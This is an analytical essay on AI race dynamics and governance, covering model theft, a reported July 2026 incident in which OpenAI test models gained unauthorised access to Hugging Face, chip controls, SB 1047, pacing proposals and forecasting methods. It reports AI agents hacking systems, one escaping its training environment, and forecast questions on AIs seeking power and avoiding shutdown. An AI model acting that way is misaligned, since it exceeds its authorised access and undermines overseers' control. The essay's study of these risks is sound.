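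Whether those eleven months are decisive depends on how far both sides are from the capability that matters. In the table, this is assumed to be one, such as automating AI research, that the leader could turn into a permanent advantage if nobody else had it for six months.

| When the leader gets the capability | When the rival gets it without the theft | When the rival gets it with the theft | Rival's delay after the leader |
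|---|---|---|---|
| Already has it | Month 12 | Month 1 | Falls from 12 months to 1 |
| Month 3 | Month 18 | Month 7 | Falls from 15 months to 4 |
| Month 12 | Month 36 | Month 25 | Falls from 24 months to 13 |

The theft prevents a permanent advantage in the top two rows, where it brings the delay below six months. In the bottom row it saves as much time, but the leader still has thirteen months alone and gains a permanent advantage. A single theft never puts the rival ahead here, because the rival starts a month late and advances more slowly. A thief who kept access and took every new model could stay about a month behind for as long as nobody noticed.

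The result also depends on what the rival could get legally. If someone was going to release an equally capable open-weight model in three months, the theft in the top row would save the rival about three months instead of eleven.

A rival that obtains a model needs enough computing power to run it as well as to train the next one. OpenAI's proof about fluid flow took about 10,000 AI agents 88 hours. A thief with the same model and a tenth of the computing power would have needed about 37 days, assuming the work could be spread out evenly. Such a delay matters a great deal if the two sides are racing to do research, though it hardly matters for a single proof.

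A stolen model can also become less useful as the leading models improve. For example, a model stolen to break into computer systems might stop being useful once it is four months behind the leader, because newer models have helped defenders fix the flaws it can find. If the thief needs a month to set it up, that leaves three months of use. If the leader starts to progress twice as fast, the model will fall equally far behind in two months, leaving only one month of use. Some abilities don't become less useful in this way. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon would remain dangerous however good the leader's later models were.

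### The Hugging Face incident as a possible warning

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models and datasets. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the incident "very weird and unprecedented" in an interview with CBS News (*CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI*, 2026).

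An incident that does little direct damage can still matter as a warning, but only if it changes what people do about a larger danger and they were not already about to make that change.

The cyberattack on Hugging Face changed what American politicians discussed. Within days of its disclosure, members of both parties proposed a law on emergency shutdowns (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*). By the end of September there had also been a lawsuit and a Senate hearing (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), where senators disagreed about whether slowing AI down would give China the lead. Delangue, Hugging Face's CEO, thought existing cybersecurity laws were probably enough (Bolt, 2026, *Even After an AI Cyberattack, Hugging Face’s CEO Says We Doesn’t Need*).

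Questions from politicians are weak evidence of a lasting effect. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* that Senator Josh Hawley had sent OpenAI sixteen questions, with a deadline of 1 October. In June 2023, Hawley and another senator had also questioned Meta about the LLaMA leak, but Meta released Llama 2 to the public six weeks later.

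Changes inside companies may matter more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes steps to strengthen security, monitoring and alignment (making models pursue what their developers intend). OpenAI had a direct reason to act and could do so without waiting for a vote. The incident also exposed a problem for defenders. iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face* reports that the safeguards on commercial models led analysts to switch to a Chinese one. If American companies respond by giving security teams easier access to their models, researchers could trace that specific change to the July incident.

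Without the Hugging Face incident, another would probably have served as a warning. Newsroom America summarises an MIT Technology Review report on a "string" of cyberattacks by AI agents, so another case might have drawn similar attention within months. But that case could have been much more harmful. If the Hugging Face incident led developers to fix a weakness that would otherwise have allowed a serious attack, its effect includes preventing the damage from that attack. To find out whether it did, researchers would need to know which safeguards each developer had planned before July, which it added afterwards, and whether any of the added safeguards later stopped an attack.

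## Government policy and decisions inside AI companies

A choice by a few people can be harder to replace than a technical breakthrough. If one laboratory misses a discovery, another can still make it, and several teams were close behind Google when it published the transformer. But laws and company charters give some decisions to one person or one board, and the chance to decide may not return for years. Nobody else can sign a bill that a governor vetoes, and only OpenAI's directors could dismiss its chief executive in November 2023.

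Even if a decision had gone the other way, the pressures behind it might soon have led someone to make it anyway. Voters, investors and rival companies keep pushing after a decision goes against them, and people who reach the same office tend to have similar views. One test is to ask whether the person most likely to have held the office instead would have made the same decision. If so, it didn't matter who made it, though the decision itself may still have had a large effect. Another test is to suppose that the same person had decided the opposite, and ask how long that decision would have lasted.

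### Policy windows

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained why chances to change policy are rare. He drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. In his account, three things develop more or less separately: the problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists have ready, and the political situation, including who holds office. A *policy window* is a short period when all three line up, so advocates can attach a finished proposal to an urgent problem while leaders are willing to act.

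A crisis or an election can open a policy window without warning, while expiring laws and annual budgets open others on schedule. Windows usually close quickly, because attention shifts, sympathetic officials leave, or people believe they have dealt with the problem. A proposal often exists long before the problem that gets it adopted. Supporters of urban mass transit, for example, presented it first as an answer to traffic congestion, then pollution, and later energy shortages.

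Suppose windows for a reform open every w years, and the reform succeeds in a share q of them. Missing a window then delays the reform by w ÷ q years on average. For a bill that legislators can reintroduce every year and pass half the time, the average delay is two years. For a treaty with a window every ten years and a one-in-five chance each time, it is fifty years. By comparison, DeepSeek had a working preview of a reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI released the first one.

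### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) studies this proposal and the years around it, 1944 to 1951, for lessons about other dangerous technologies.

The proposal began as a report by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior diplomat, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company. The committee wanted an international authority to own or manage the world's uranium mines and every plant that could produce material for a bomb. Any national plant of that kind would break the rules, so inspectors would not have to judge whether it was peaceful.

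President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch did so on 14 June 1946. He added that no great power should be able to veto the punishment of a country that cheated. The United States would hand over its knowledge and bombs in stages, giving up the bombs only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban the bomb and destroy existing stocks within three months, and the great powers would keep their vetoes. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan on 30 December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet agreement the plan could not work, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

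Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Under Baruch's sequence, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its programme while the United States still had bombs. Gromyko wanted the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check for a secret Soviet programme, though the United States would still have known how to build more.

The smallest change a historian could imagine is removing Baruch's condition about the veto. This probably would not have been enough to win Soviet agreement, since the Soviet government also objected to foreign ownership of its mines and plants. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and his spies had already supplied much of the design.

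An earlier approach might have had a better chance. The physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to talk to Stalin before using the bomb, and both refused. In September 1945 Henry Stimson, the outgoing secretary of war, proposed a direct offer to Moscow instead of a debate at the United Nations. Either proposal might have made the arms race less hostile, but it seems much less likely that either would have persuaded Stalin to accept foreign inspectors and do without a bomb that his main rival had already used.

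The answer therefore depends on which outcome is meant. International ownership of atomic energy was probably out of reach in 1946, no matter who presented the plan. Weaker agreements were possible but came much later, with an international inspection agency in 1957 and a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that frightening technologies can win broad support for radical plans, but that this support can be weak or cynical. They also think policymaking in those years looked more like muddling through than grand strategy. In Kingdon's terms, Hiroshima supplied the problem and Acheson and Lilienthal supplied the proposal, but the politics had to be right in both Washington and Moscow. If two governments are each ready for an agreement one year in five, independently of each other, both are ready in only one year in 25. A shared shock improves those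 odds, but Hiroshima evidently didn't improve them enough to produce an agreement.

### The chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022, the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the fastest AI chips and the machines for making advanced chips. Because it did this by regulation, a fairly small group of officials could act without a vote in Congress.

Those officials could have chosen a weaker rule or none, but pressure for one was already strong. The first Trump administration had cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced chips and pressed the Netherlands to withhold its best chipmaking machines from China. Republicans and Democrats both wanted to keep China behind. ChatGPT appeared 54 days after the rule and made the importance of AI chips obvious. If officials had done nothing that October, they would probably have acted within a year or so.

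Chinese companies got much of the benefit of such a delay anyway. Nvidia soon designed versions of its chips that stayed within the limits by exchanging data more slowly, and it sold them until officials tightened the rule in October 2023. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 of these chips.

The later effect is probably larger, but estimates of it are rough. One approach starts from the growth in computing power used to train leading models, which has been about fivefold a year. At that rate, if the controls halved the computing power a Chinese company could use, it would be about five months behind where it would have been without them. A cut to a third would put it eight months behind, and a cut to a tenth 17 months. These figures assume that the company can't compensate with better methods or by distilling American models, so they probably overstate how far the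 quality of its best model would lag. They may understate the effect on how many copies of that model it can run.

Nobody knows how much the ban on chip exports has reduced China's supply of advanced chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. An American official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who had no obvious reason to overstate the ban's effect, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban and not a lack of money.

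Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that leading Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. Some of that gap would exist without export controls, so it seems reasonable to guess that the controls have set the best Chinese models back by a few months.

The export controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to use domestic chips and the Chinese government a reason to subsidise them. If China develops a competitive chip industry several years sooner as a result, the controls may end up helping it in the 2030s, even if they slowed it in the 2020s.

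The later changes depended much more on individuals. In May 2025 the Trump administration dropped a rule from Biden's last days in office that would have limited chip sales to most of the world. The administration's ban on Nvidia's H20 lasted about three months. A different president could plausibly have made neither change, but a policy that one president can reverse within months may not last long enough to have much effect. Chinese officials also influenced the outcome by discouraging companies from buying chips that Washington had allowed. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has asked Congress to pass three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Laws are harder to undo than regulations, so passing these bills would probably have a more lasting effect than changing the rules again.

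### OpenAI's board

Four OpenAI directors voted to remove Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, after three departures from the board earlier that year had given them an unusual opportunity. One of the four, Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, later testified that he had considered the removal for at least a year and had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with Altman.

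The OpenAI board's vote to remove Sam Altman in November 2023 had almost no effect on who was running the company that December. Altman was back in charge by then, and he would have been in charge if the vote had never happened.

The more interesting alternative is that the board held out. By Monday 20 November it had appointed its second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear. Sutskever changed sides that day and signed the staff letter, but the other three directors still had the votes to refuse, though little other leverage. The crisis threatened an upcoming sale of staff shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Microsoft supplied the computing power, had rights to use OpenAI's technology and was offering all the staff jobs. If the three had refused, most of the researchers might have continued the same work at Microsoft, outside the control of any non-profit board.

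The directors therefore had great influence over whether Altman lost his job for a few days, but much less over how fast AI developed. The next board was friendlier to Altman. In March 2024, a law firm's review found that his conduct had not required his removal, and he regained his board seat.

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a more conventional company, in which the original non-profit held about 26 percent. The old board might have resisted or demanded a larger share for the non-profit. But any board would have faced the same pressure, because OpenAI needed far more money than donors could give and investors wanted ordinary shares. The crisis therefore probably affected the terms of the restructuring more than its direction.

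### The veto of SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, be able to shut their models down, protect whistleblowers and, from 2026, hire outside auditors every year. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic said the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

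Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. The legislature could have overridden the veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, but it had not overridden any governor since about 1980. Of the four AI cases here, this one comes closest to a decision by a single person.

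It was also partly replaceable. Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year after the veto he signed SB 53, a narrower law by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. How long the veto delayed matters depends on which part of SB 1047 someone cares about:

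| What SB 1047 would have required | When a substitute came | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety plans and protection for whistleblowers | SB 53 took effect in January 2026 | About a year |
| Yearly outside audits | Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires them | Still running |
| A legal duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Neither law creates one, though ordinary liability law covers some of it | Still running |

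Few models were large enough to fall under SB 1047 in 2025, and most of their developers already had safety frameworks, so the bill might have changed little for a year. The bill's audits could have mattered more, because they would have begun before the Hugging Face incident of July 2026. An auditor might have noticed the weakness that made the incident possible, or might only have checked that OpenAI had followed its own plan.

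Signing the bill could also have increased support for a federal ban on state AI laws. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban. If a stricter law had been in force in California, the companies would have had more reason to fight for the ban, and senators who disliked the law might have joined them.

### The call to slow down in 2026

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that 1,134 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the means to pace AI development. Two months later, Amodei (2026), the head of one of those companies, agreed with them in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI, and the Hugging Face incident had alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months,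 a similar but more capable swarm of AI agents could take over computers across the entire internet.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do at once. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. The second step may break competition law because competitors would be agreeing to slow down, so Amodei asked the US government for a waiver.

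He also argues in his essay that the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling capable ones. He compares this to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to think that a year of technical research is worth more in 2026 than it was in 2023. It applies less well to laws and institutions, which take years to build regardless of what the models can do. SB 53, for example, took effect 15 months after the veto that led to it.

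If Amodei had not called for a slowdown, Altman, Elon Musk or OpenAI's chief scientist would probably have made a similar proposal within weeks, given the staff letter and the July incident. Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment, and Musk agreed too. OpenAI's chief scientist had already said that no company had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling up at full speed.

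In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted much of the diagnosis but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and was about to sell shares to the public. In his view, money determines how technology develops unless regulation changes the incentives. If he is right, companies will keep their promises only while doing so costs them little money, so the expensive promises are better evidence.

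### A training run put back to January

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic had also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to alignment and related projects. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model to help build better ones.

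Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. That shows what the delay might cost Anthropic. It doesn't show how much later dangerous abilities will arrive, which is what Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimated with a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group:

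| Measure | Median delay in the group's model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay, with other research continuing | 2–3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| A 14-day waiting period, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work |
| A waiting period of 60–90 days, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months and 3.5–5 months |

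By this estimate, the six-week pause delays dangerous capabilities by only about a twentieth of that time, or roughly two days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly understates the effect. The delay is short because the company can keep improving its methods while it waits, then use them in the run that starts in January. A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to every new model and restricts the use of AI to speed up research.

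The delay could matter more for the security work Anthropic does in that time than for slowing AI down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra security lowers the chance that someone steals the new model's weights by five percentage points, and that a theft would save a rival 11 months. The expected effect on the rival is then 0.05 × 11 months, or about 17 days.

If Anthropic's leaders had decided otherwise, the run would have started in November, and nobody outside the company could have stopped it. A rival could also cancel out the delay by moving faster, though OpenAI has not clearly done so yet. In September, after an AI agent escaped from its training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its own most capable models and said the competitive disadvantage was real.

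### OpenAI's common limits

On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people and loosen them as safety methods improve. Kaplan describes an earlier version from OpenAI's chief scientist, in which each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. OpenAI favours a limit based largely on pretraining loss. Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed drawbacks of using pretraining loss.

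Shared limits would address the main weakness of Anthropic's delay, which is that a company slowing down alone may just fall behind its competitors. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that crossed it. The Baruch Plan answered the last two questions, and the Soviet Union rejected those answers. OpenAI's proposal may have been easier to welcome because it didn't answer them.

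### Whether American companies can buy enough time alone

Lifland supports much of Amodei's programme, including risk assessments, mandatory testing and outside evaluators. His main objection is that he thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, American companies would resume research as slowly as they could without losing.

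Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because of the benefits AI could bring. He hopes for an extra year or two, but estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Even if American companies used up their entire lead by slowing down, they would gain only the low end of the time he hopes for. The rest would have to come from tighter export controls, better protection against theft and distillation, or a slowdown in China.

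They disagree most about how hard alignment is. If it takes a year of careful work, domestic pacing could provide nearly that much time, and a failed negotiation would do limited harm. If it takes ten years, a six-week delay and a 90-day waiting period are useful mainly as practice. Nobody has a reliable estimate, and both men are reasoning about systems that don't exist yet.

### What the US government wants

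President Trump rejected a slowdown two days after Amodei's September essay. He said guardrails were possible but that "whoever wins with AI wins". On 29 September, he and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Newsom's veto had kept audits out of California law exactly two years before the accord was signed.

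Trump set up a task force on AI in October under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). A month later, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards had been told to report informally to a White House office as well. The centre's independence matters because it would be an obvious candidate to check any limits the companies agreed on.

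The administration is more firmly opposed to international rules. Before the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, meet in Miami in December, it planned to press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). On 19 November Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI's "bad elements" need careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", while the headline of Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) uses the word "robust" instead. The difference matters because someone who opposes global rules could still accept strict American ones.

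At the start of December 2026, the federal government was relying on voluntary promises, and states had passed most of the American laws on AI. Two of Kingdon's three conditions for a policy window were in place, since the July incident had provided a problem and the companies had offered proposals. The third, politics, could change soon. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, expected the balance of power in Washington to shift and noted growing calls for restrictions. But to enact them, Congress would need Trump's signature or two-thirds of both houses. In September, Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, thought major safety legislation was unlikely before a serious incident.

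An agreement with China looks further away, though not impossible. President Xi called for cooperation on AI safety at the time of Trump's Shenzhen speech, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Amodei also credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would require much less of either government than inspections.

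## Forecasting questions that reveal which events matter

A forecaster at the end of 2026 could watch for hundreds of events, from the theft of a frontier model to the opening of a hotline between Washington and Beijing, but most would barely change a sensible estimate of how AI will turn out. Researchers have spent decades studying who predicts well, and much less time studying which questions are worth asking. In a class that Edge (2015) published, Philip Tetlock said that organisers of forecasting tournaments should also consider how much their questions reveal. This is difficult because organisers can score only narrow, precisely worded questions, while people mostly argue about broad ones.

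### Building a conditional tree

A *conditional tree* links narrow questions to a broad one by diagramming events that would make a later outcome more or less likely. It gives the probability of each event, and the probability of the outcome if that event does or doesn't happen. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of the method at the Forecasting Research Institute. The outcome in that test was human extinction caused by AI before 2100, with extinction defined as a world population below 5,000.

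They worked in five stages:

1. They interviewed 24 people for about an hour each. Of these, 21 were experts on AI or existential risk, and three were *superforecasters*, people with an unusually accurate record of predicting world events. Each gave a probability of extinction, then named events that had at least a 10 percent chance of happening and would change that probability a lot.
2. A writing team turned the answers into 75 questions that someone could settle later. One expert had named the arrival of AI that plans and understands its strategic position, as the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines it. The team's question was whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90 percent confident such a system existed.
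3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question. Their answers helped the researchers choose 13 for closer study.
4. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13, estimating how likely the event was and how likely extinction would be if it happened.
5. They did the same for ten popular AI questions from Metaculus and Manifold, two websites where anyone can make forecasts.

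Eleven experts also answered random selections of the questions, so each question they saw had only four to six expert answers.

### What an answer is worth

McCaslin and colleagues scored each question by its *value of information*, which here means how far the answer should move someone's forecast, on average. If U is the outcome and c is the event in the question, the score is

P(c) × D(P(U if c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U if not c), P(U))

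where D(a, b) = a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)). D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two forecasts are, and it is zero when they are the same. The researchers divided each score by the highest possible score, which would go to a question that revealed U itself.

The variance formula for resolved uncertainty, p(1 − p)(v1 − v0)², gives a similar answer to the institute's formula with less algebra. Suppose someone puts the risk of a catastrophe at 10 percent and the chance of an indicator (p) at 20 percent. The risk is 30 percent if the indicator occurs (v1) and 5 percent if it doesn't (v0), which is consistent with the overall risk because 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.10. An oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen would remove all the uncertainty, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.090. The indicator removes 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.25² = 0.010, or about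 11 percent of that. The institute's formula gives about 14 percent.

A question can improve a forecast without improving any decision. Suppose the catastrophe would do 100 units of damage and a safeguard would halve the risk. At 10 percent risk, the safeguard saves 5 units on average. If it costs 8, a government should wait and buy it only if the indicator occurs, when it would save 15. Knowing the answer first is worth 0.2 × (15 − 8) = 1.4 units, as long as waiting does no harm. If the safeguard costs only 2, the government should buy it whatever the answer, since it saves 2.5 even at 5 percent risk. If it costs 20, the government should never buy it. At either of these prices, the indicator is just as informative, but it is worth nothing to the government because it wouldn't change the decision.

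### Nine times as informative, according to eight people

The institute's questions that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as the popular ones (p = .025, meaning that a gap this large would arise about one time in 40 if there were no real difference). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but chance could more easily explain it (p = .10). The table gives some of the scores as a percentage of the maximum:

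| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't noticeably reduce the risk | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling, using their money or the like | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, no AGI exists that tests and experts suggest is aligned | 0.37% | 14.71% |
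| By 2030, an AI passes a particular Turing test (popular question) | 0.27% | 0.15% |

One person's answers can change these averages a lot. One superforecaster gave the second event in the table only a 0.5 percent chance, but would have raised the probability of extinction from 0.1 to 10 percent if it happened. By the institute's formula, the question resolves 25 percent of that person's uncertainty. Without that person's answers, the average falls from 3.55 percent to about 0.5. The variance formula would have scored the same answers at only 5 percent, so for rare outcomes the ranking also depends on the formula.

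None of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant. The filtering also worked badly for the experts. The researchers had asked colleagues to guess which questions experts would find informative, and included a couple of low-ranked questions as a check. One of these, about AI systems buying things on their own, came second among the experts' questions for 2030. Some of the 62 questions the researchers set aside may therefore be better than those they kept.

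The comparison with popular questions is also a little unfair, since people on forecasting sites choose questions that interest them and aren't trying to learn about extinction. It is still useful to know that popularity is a poor guide. The superforecasters, for example, learned almost nothing from a well-known question about chess.

The wording of a question also affects which events count. The Hugging Face incident involved hacking, one of the behaviours the power-seeking question covers, but the question resolves as "yes" only if the developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI that cost more than $5 million.

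Producing such questions takes a lot of work, but a small contest at a 2023 forecasting conference suggests that a language model might do some of it. According to *The promise of conditional forecasting for parameterizing our models of the world*, judges there rated questions from a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 as more informative, on average, than those the attendees wrote. More forecasters would help with the small sample. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) invites the public to forecast extinction, four of the indicators, and extinction given each of the four.

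### What would move the worried and the sceptical

People who disagree about AI might hope that some event in the next few years will show who is right. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2024) describes an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Over eight weeks in 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, mostly superforecasters, looked for questions whose answers would change their minds by 2030. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31.

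At the start of the project, the median worried participant gave a 25 percent chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the median sceptic gave 0.10 percent. By the end the figures were 20 and 0.12 percent, and many participants said the project's arguments hadn't caused the change. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main reason they disagreed.

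One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. A "yes" would alarm the sceptics, who wanted real demonstrations. A "no" would reassure the worried group, because several years of progress would have passed without these abilities appearing. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair of one sceptic and one worried forecaster.

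A single question is rarely very informative about a small risk, because any event that would greatly raise the estimate must itself be unlikely. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12 percent, but would raise it to 20 percent after a certain event, can't think that event is more than 0.6 percent likely, because 0.006 × 0.20 = 0.0012. If they thought it was more likely, their current estimate would have to be higher.

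The two groups' other leading questions differed. The worried group mostly wanted to know about alignment and alignment research, while the sceptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems that had harmfully sought power. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (88 and 90 percent). The worried group therefore already expected AI to be powerful, but were unsure whether anyone could control it. The sceptics distrusted long theoretical arguments and thought the world usually changes slowly, so they gave more weight to actual harm. The often-discussed near-term economic effects did little to change either group's estimate.

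The same event can move people's forecasts in opposite directions. In the conditional-tree survey, learning that no aligned AGI existed by 2070 would have multiplied the experts' estimate of extinction risk by 1.5 on average, and the superforecasters' by 0.8. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took this as a sign that nobody had built AGI. The eight superforecasters in that survey also took part in the adversarial collaboration, so the two projects are not independent evidence about what sceptics think.

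### A thermometer does not cause a fever

McCaslin and colleagues did not ask their interviewees to name only causes, so a high score shows what to watch but not necessarily what to change. Similarly, a high thermometer reading is good evidence of a fever, but changing the reading would not cure it.

Experts questioned by the Forecasting Research Institute thought extinction would be more likely if AI systems had already taken away many people's basic freedoms by 2030. A reader of the institute's summary pointed out that such a "warning shot" could also reduce the risk by frightening governments into acting. The institute replied that very few experts had answered that question. It added that in the adversarial collaboration, the worried group said a series of increasingly deadly incidents would lower its estimate of the risk, mostly for the reason the reader gave.

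An incident can raise a forecast while reducing the risk. In this invented example, AI turns out to be dangerous in 200 of 1,000 possible worlds and mostly safe in the other 800:

| Kind of AI | Worlds with a warning incident | Catastrophes among them | Worlds without one | Catastrophes among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 100 | 30 | 100 | 40 |
| Mostly safe | 40 | 1 | 760 | 38 |
| All worlds | 140 | 31 (22%) | 860 | 78 (9%) |

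Someone who hears of an incident should raise their probability of catastrophe from 11 to 22 percent, because incidents happen mostly where AI is dangerous. But the incident itself lowers the risk, from 40 to 30 percent in worlds where AI is dangerous and from 5 to 2.5 percent in the others. Across 1,000 worlds, there would be 80 catastrophes if every world had an incident and 120 if none did. A government that prevented every incident because of the forecast would therefore make catastrophe more likely.

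Statisticians write the first quantity as P(Y | X), the probability of Y when X happens, and the second as P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y when someone makes X happen. The leverage formula requires P(Y | do(X)), but most surveys and markets give P(Y | X).

### Conditional markets and decisions by lot

In a *conditional market*, people bet on an outcome and get their money back if a stated condition doesn't come true. Suppose that in October 2023 one market had priced OpenAI's value a year later if the board removed Sam Altman, and another had priced it if the board kept him. A lower price in the first could mean that traders expected his removal to damage the company. But traders might also have priced it lower because boards usually remove a chief executive after discovering something bad, so the removal would be a sign of trouble even if it helped the company.

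Drawing lots solves this problem. A board could promise to decide by lot in one case out of 20 and cancel the bets in the other 19. A random decision reveals nothing about the company, so the difference between the two prices would estimate the decision's effect. But bets would count so rarely that the market would have to pay about 20 times as much when they did. The board would also have to obey the draw, and few boards would dismiss a chief executive at random.

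A board could instead promise to choose whichever option has the better price. If the directors first publish everything they know, or trade on it, their choice won't reveal anything that traders haven't already taken into account. But the board never tries the option with the worse price, so traders who priced it too low lose nothing. Yiling Chen and colleagues proved in 2011 that traders have a reason to be honest about every option only if the decision-maker has some chance of picking each one.

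Randomising works best for decisions that come up often. For example, an AI company with many models could choose at random which ones to hold back for two weeks before using them in research, but nobody can randomise a treaty in this way.

### Practising on simulated worlds

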